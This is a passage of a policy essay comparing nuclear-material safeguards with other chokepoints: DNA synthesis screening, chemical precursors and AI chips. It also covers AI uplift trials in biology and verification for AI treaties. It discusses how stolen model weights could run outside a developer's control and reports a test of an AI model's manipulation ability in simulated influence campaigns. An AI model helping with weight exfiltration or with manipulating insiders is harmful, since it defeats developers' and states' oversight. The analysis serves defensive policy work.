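Filtering training data is also less promising for nuclear weapons than for subjects whose dangerous knowledge is new and confined to a few papers. The basic physics is in textbooks, and a model without it would be useless to reactor engineers and inspectors. The Livermore physicists produced a credible design in the 1960s from open literature. A user who has the relevant documents can also give them to a model that wasn't trained on them, and a capable model can work out some of what is missing. The best candidates for removal are specialised documents that describe practical work in detail, since those would be hardest for a model to reconstruct from general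 science. Developers would need help from an agency like the NNSA to identify them, and the agency might not want to reveal which ones matter.

### Relying on someone else's control

There is a strong case for giving nuclear weapons a lower priority when it comes to ordinary users, because they have no fissile material. A state that has material can usually find people who know how to use it, as North Korea did before chatbots existed. Developers also have limited staff and can run better tests on biology, where less of the knowledge is secret. Finally, an overly cautious model would refuse to help students and reactor engineers.

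The weakness in this reasoning is that developers are relying on a control they neither run nor monitor. OpenAI cited access to fissile material as a barrier in April 2025. Two months later, the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. In May 2026, when inspectors had still not regained access, OpenAI described the barrier in almost the same words and did not mention Iran. The omission probably made little practical difference, since Iran has its own experienced engineers, but it suggests that OpenAI's assessment does not depend on how well the barrier is working.

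OpenAI promises to review its research topics periodically. It could make that promise more useful by naming outside events that would trigger a review, such as a confirmed theft of a significant quantity or a long break in inspections of weapons-usable material. This would take almost no effort, because the press reports the IAEA's findings on Iran every few months.

Developers also treat access to material as a fixed obstacle, when AI might help people get past it. Their hacking thresholds cover part of this danger, since a model that can break into a company's network could also break into a nuclear plant's. They cover manipulation of people less well, although thieves usually depend on insiders. OpenAI's 2025 revision, which moved nuclear risk to its research list, also removed persuasion from the framework. The company's 2026 framework brings manipulation back because the law requires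 it, but sets no tiers for it and describes the approach as exploratory.

Anthropic tests its models for manipulation. In simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because the targets were simulated rather than human. An influence campaign also tries to sway many people, while a thief might need to win over only one employee, and a model could be much better at one task than the other.

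## What does the nuclear case imply for other physical chokepoints?

AI developers give nuclear weapons a low priority partly because few people can obtain fissile material. Governments and researchers hope that other scarce inputs can limit other dangers in the same way. The main candidates are synthetic DNA for biological weapons, certain industrial chemicals for chemical weapons, and advanced computer chips for AI.

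### Six properties of a strong chokepoint

Controls on fissile material work as well as they do for six reasons:

- Nothing can replace it. A group that fails to get HEU or plutonium cannot build a nuclear weapon from something easier to buy.
- It does not copy itself. Someone who has used up one significant quantity must find another for a second weapon, and risks discovery again.
- A weapon needs a countable amount, so inspectors can decide how large a loss matters and check for it.
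- Making it takes a large plant that outsiders can often see.
- Few people have an honest use for it, so an unexpected buyer stands out.
- An outside body, the IAEA, has a legal right to go and look.

Counting a material achieves little if a weapon-maker can use a substitute or grow more of it, however good the inspectors are. Visible facilities, countable amounts and a small number of users make a control cheaper and more reliable. A right of access lets someone outside the country notice when the control has stopped working.

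The table applies the test to fissile material and the three other inputs.

| Property | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | Chemical precursors | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | Yes | No: natural samples exist, and other ways to alter DNA | Partly: some common chemicals are toxic enough | Partly: weaker chips in larger numbers |
| Does not copy itself | Yes | No, once it is part of a living agent | Yes | Yes for chips, no for the models they train |
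| Needed in countable amounts | Yes, kilograms | No | Loosely: a few kilograms can kill | Yes for training a model, hardly for running one |
| Large, visible plant | Yes | No: a machine can fit on a desk | No: ordinary chemical plants | Yes: chip factories and big data centres |
| Few honest users | Yes | No | No, except for the most dangerous chemicals | No, though a few companies buy most of them |
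| Outside body with a right of access | Yes, in most states | No | Yes | No |

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can type a genetic sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. A malicious customer might order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so many suppliers screen their orders. They check who the customer is and use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff ask what the customer wants the DNA for, then fill, refuse or report the order.

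Screening biological orders is closer to export licensing than to material accounting, because suppliers judge the order and the buyer rather than the amount. Accounting by quantity would fail because living agents reproduce. One bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a million in ten hours, so the equivalent of a significant quantity is a single living cell or virus particle. An employee could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and the laboratory's records would still balance. Suppliers also have only one chance to stop a buyer, since someone who has a working organism never needs to order it again.

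On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 screening framework, which had relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, with a policy that adds outside checks and penalties. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) using a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and report flagged orders. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole institution. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

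The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write the rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

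Other countries have looser arrangements. In October 2024, Britain published guidance for all users and suppliers in the country, but it does not have the force of law. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American guidance, with identity checks on every order and a request every 18 months for customers to update their details. The EU had no harmonised, mandatory screening in mid-2026, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, which compared the main jurisdictions. *Closing the implementation gap* explains that the EU's planned Biotech Act is partly meant to prevent misuse of biotechnology. In June, ministers reached a consensus on a directive that is part of the package, Euronews reported in *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026).

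*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that an international technical standard for screening appeared in 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it. The scrutiny an order receives can therefore depend more on where the buyer places it than on how dangerous the sequence is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) are more hopeful. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, they suggest that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules voluntarily to keep access to the American market.

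Desktop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from anyone. Under the new US policy, grantees may buy only machines that run a job after a verified screener has authorised it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that this leaves out the many machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*). She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but worries that a buyer could spread an order across several suppliers. The Khan network bought centrifuge parts in much the same way.

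AI may also weaken the screening software, which compares orders with known dangerous sequences, because biological design tools can produce sequences that it might not recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a partial answer, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins. This would help only if the designer used a tool that adds the watermark.

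*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that indicate how tight the control could become: more than 80 per cent of companies screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a simplification, if a randomly chosen supplier had an 80 per cent chance of screening and screening worked 90 per cent of the time, that supplier would stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time. A buyer who tried five such suppliers would have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order, but also a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Screening at that level would therefore protect people mainly if suppliers reported refusals and somebody investigated them quickly.

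Monrad and colleagues also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The US policy makes this harder, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need the list, but attackers can also use it to work out which companies are not on it.

### A trial with 153 novices

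A person who has the DNA still needs the skill to make a virus from it, and AI developers set biological thresholds for their models partly because AI might supply that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether it does. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

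Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). But AI seemed to help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

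The trial does not rule out that AI makes a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and better ones might make fewer of the errors in genetic sequences and materials that held participants back.

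The trial also provides little evidence about DNA as a chokepoint, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials. It does show how much the need for hands-on skill protects people once supply is no longer a problem. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, and more than half of those nine did so without AI. The tasks were simpler than a real project, and participants did not have to combine them into one. Even so, a barrier that 6 per cent of beginners can pass in two months is much weaker than the one Libya's technicians faced with their imported centrifuges.

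### Chemical precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest counterpart to nuclear safeguards. Nearly every state has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives declarations from governments and inspects their chemical plants. The convention lists toxic chemicals and their *precursors*, the ingredients for making them, in three schedules.

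| Schedule | What it covers | Civilian use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest precursors | Almost none | A state may hold no more than one tonne in total |
| 2 | Other dangerous chemicals and precursors | Moderate, for example in inks | Governments declare plants above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Very large, for example in plastics and detergents | Governments declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

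Schedule 1 chemicals have few legitimate users, so any unexplained stock is suspicious. Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary commercial goods, and accounting cannot control them. If a plant made 10,000 tonnes a year and measured its output to within 0.1 per cent, twice as accurate as the IAEA's standard figure for enrichment plants, the uncertainty would still be 10 tonnes. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway used only a few litres of nerve agent.

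OPCW inspectors therefore check that a plant's equipment and records fit its declared purpose and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, rather than trying to close a material balance to the kilogram. In a normal year they visit roughly 200 industrial sites out of several thousand that are open to inspection. An average site could go well over a decade without a visit, although inspectors visit riskier ones more often. A member state can also demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory. This goes further than the IAEA's powers under the Additional Protocol, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years.

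Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes allow an unusually direct comparison between uranium and chemical precursors as chokepoints. The group made no progress with uranium, but with the same money and scientists it bought chemicals through front companies and made nerve agent that killed people in two Japanese cities. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the case shows how weak the material barrier was, not how well the convention's inspections work.

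Syria illustrates the problem of substitutes. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on two towns in 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules because the world needs it to purify water and make plastics. The convention still bans its use as a weapon, but inspectors cannot control the supply.

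Bajema and Zarka, whose expert study also covered chemical weapons, expect AI to bring incremental rather than revolutionary gains in that area. This is only mildly reassuring, since a group that can already buy the ingredients may need only an incremental gain.

### Advanced AI chips

AI chips resemble fissile material most in how hard they are to make. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC's most advanced factories need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Uranium enrichment is less concentrated, with plants in 14 states.

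*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips directly with uranium. It recommends that governments keep advanced chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories, check that owners had scrapped old chips, and use features built into the chips to locate them.

A chip can help prove its location by answering a timed signal from a trusted computer. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of that computer. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

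Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium in solution. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors could use the IAEA's formula for deciding how many fuel assemblies to check. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would need to check about 230 for a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. The number rises to about 2,300 for 100 missing chips and about 20,600 for ten. Accounting would therefore work well against someone who needed thousands of chips to train a large model, but not against someone who needed a handful.

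Chips are easy to smuggle because they are small, give off no radiation and have many legitimate buyers. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which is enough to matter but a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year.

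China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei designs chips that Chinese factories produce with older equipment, and it makes up for their lower performance by linking more of them together. Kemp's argument that countries can build simple centrifuges despite export controls applies here too. Exporting governments also disagree about who should be denied chips, and they have no agreed control lists for chips like those the Nuclear Suppliers Group has for nuclear technology.

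In one respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the machines that make the dangerous product, a trained model. The model's weights are only a file. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, someone could copy it over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second in just over two hours, then run the copy on one or two servers. Counting chips would not reveal the theft, and the original would still be in place. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and call for strong protection of model weights as well as chips. But that protection depends on each developer's security, and it does nothing about open-weight models.

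### Nuclear verification as a precedent for AI treaties

An agreement between states to limit AI would need a way to verify compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how far the nuclear experience could help. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. In each of these areas, Baker found that the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had failed.

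This record is less impressive than it sounds. The strongest non-proliferation system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. Baker acknowledges that it is almost untested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying both. One attempt without a failure is compatible with almost any failure rate. Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, but Iraq's 1990 crash project was at least the start of such an attempt.

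Under the proposal for AI, states would agree rules only for training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would contain verification features, such as a record of their activity that nobody can alter unnoticed, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were present and intact. Baker expects the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and argues that states overcame comparable ones in nuclear arms control. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less.

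The argument depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing companies' data, at an acceptable price, and that work is unfinished. Baker counts an obstacle as manageable if some nuclear treaty overcame a similar one, but an AI treaty would have to overcome all the obstacles at once. States would also have to care enough to accept the burden, and Baker thought in 2023 that they probably did not yet.

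Baker's most useful lesson comes from a gap in the first comprehensive safeguards agreements, which were not designed to find secret plants. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find such plants and that most states could not build them. When Iraq proved them wrong, the IAEA could strengthen some measures at once, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent. Baker therefore recommends that a system for AI start out limited, with powers that can expand without a new treaty.

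*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, while nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether an AI system will cause harm. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to settle a dispute. This objection is strong against any treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against one that limits the number of chips, which inspectors can count. However, a count alone would not satisfy a suspicious government, because the same chips can be used to design medicines or cyberweapons.

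Limits on chips would also go out of date. The significant quantity of HEU has stayed the same for decades because physics determines how much a weapon needs, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If, for illustration, they halved it every year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,250 after three years to keep the same effect. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites.

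*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that rival powers could deter one another from seizing dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, possibly with physical attacks on data centres. It also calls for those data centres to become more transparent. Iran gave attacks and threats as its reason for keeping nuclear inspectors out, and a state that expects an attack on its data centres might do the same.

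### Four things a threat model should name

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, how they might do it and what stands in their way. A threat model that relies on a chokepoint should specify the exact input, the actor, the body that controls that actor's access to the input, and an observation that would show the control failing.

The input has to be specified exactly because "uranium" could mean ore or material enriched to 60 per cent. The actor matters because a non-state group has to steal material that a state can make. Naming the controlling body reveals cases where no such body exists, as with private purchases of DNA in the United States. The table gives examples.

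| Input | Actor | Controlling body | Sign that the control is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU or plutonium | Non-state group | The state that holds it | Police seize material that nobody had reported missing |
| Declared HEU | The state that holds it | IAEA | Inspectors cannot verify the stock for more than a month |
| Synthetic DNA | Skilled individual | Suppliers and, for US-funded research, federal agencies | Suppliers fill test orders for dangerous sequences |
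| Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | State or wealthy group | OPCW and national regulators | Investigators find them at an undeclared site |
| Advanced AI chips | State under export controls | Exporting governments | A developer trains a model that its known chips could not have trained |
| Model weights | State or group | The AI developer | A copy runs on computers outside the developer's control |

Some of these signs would come too late to prevent harm. A developer cannot recall a stolen model that is already running elsewhere, so a threat model for weights also needs an earlier sign, such as testers breaking into the developer's network. Test orders for DNA reveal a weakness before an attacker uses it. NIST is due to run such tests under the new US policy, but only if it has the money.

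Someone also has to decide in advance what will change when the sign appears. In the chain model of a weapons project, the natural response is to raise the estimate of the actor's chance of obtaining the material and recalculate the risk. For Iran's HEU, the sign in the table appeared in mid-July 2025.
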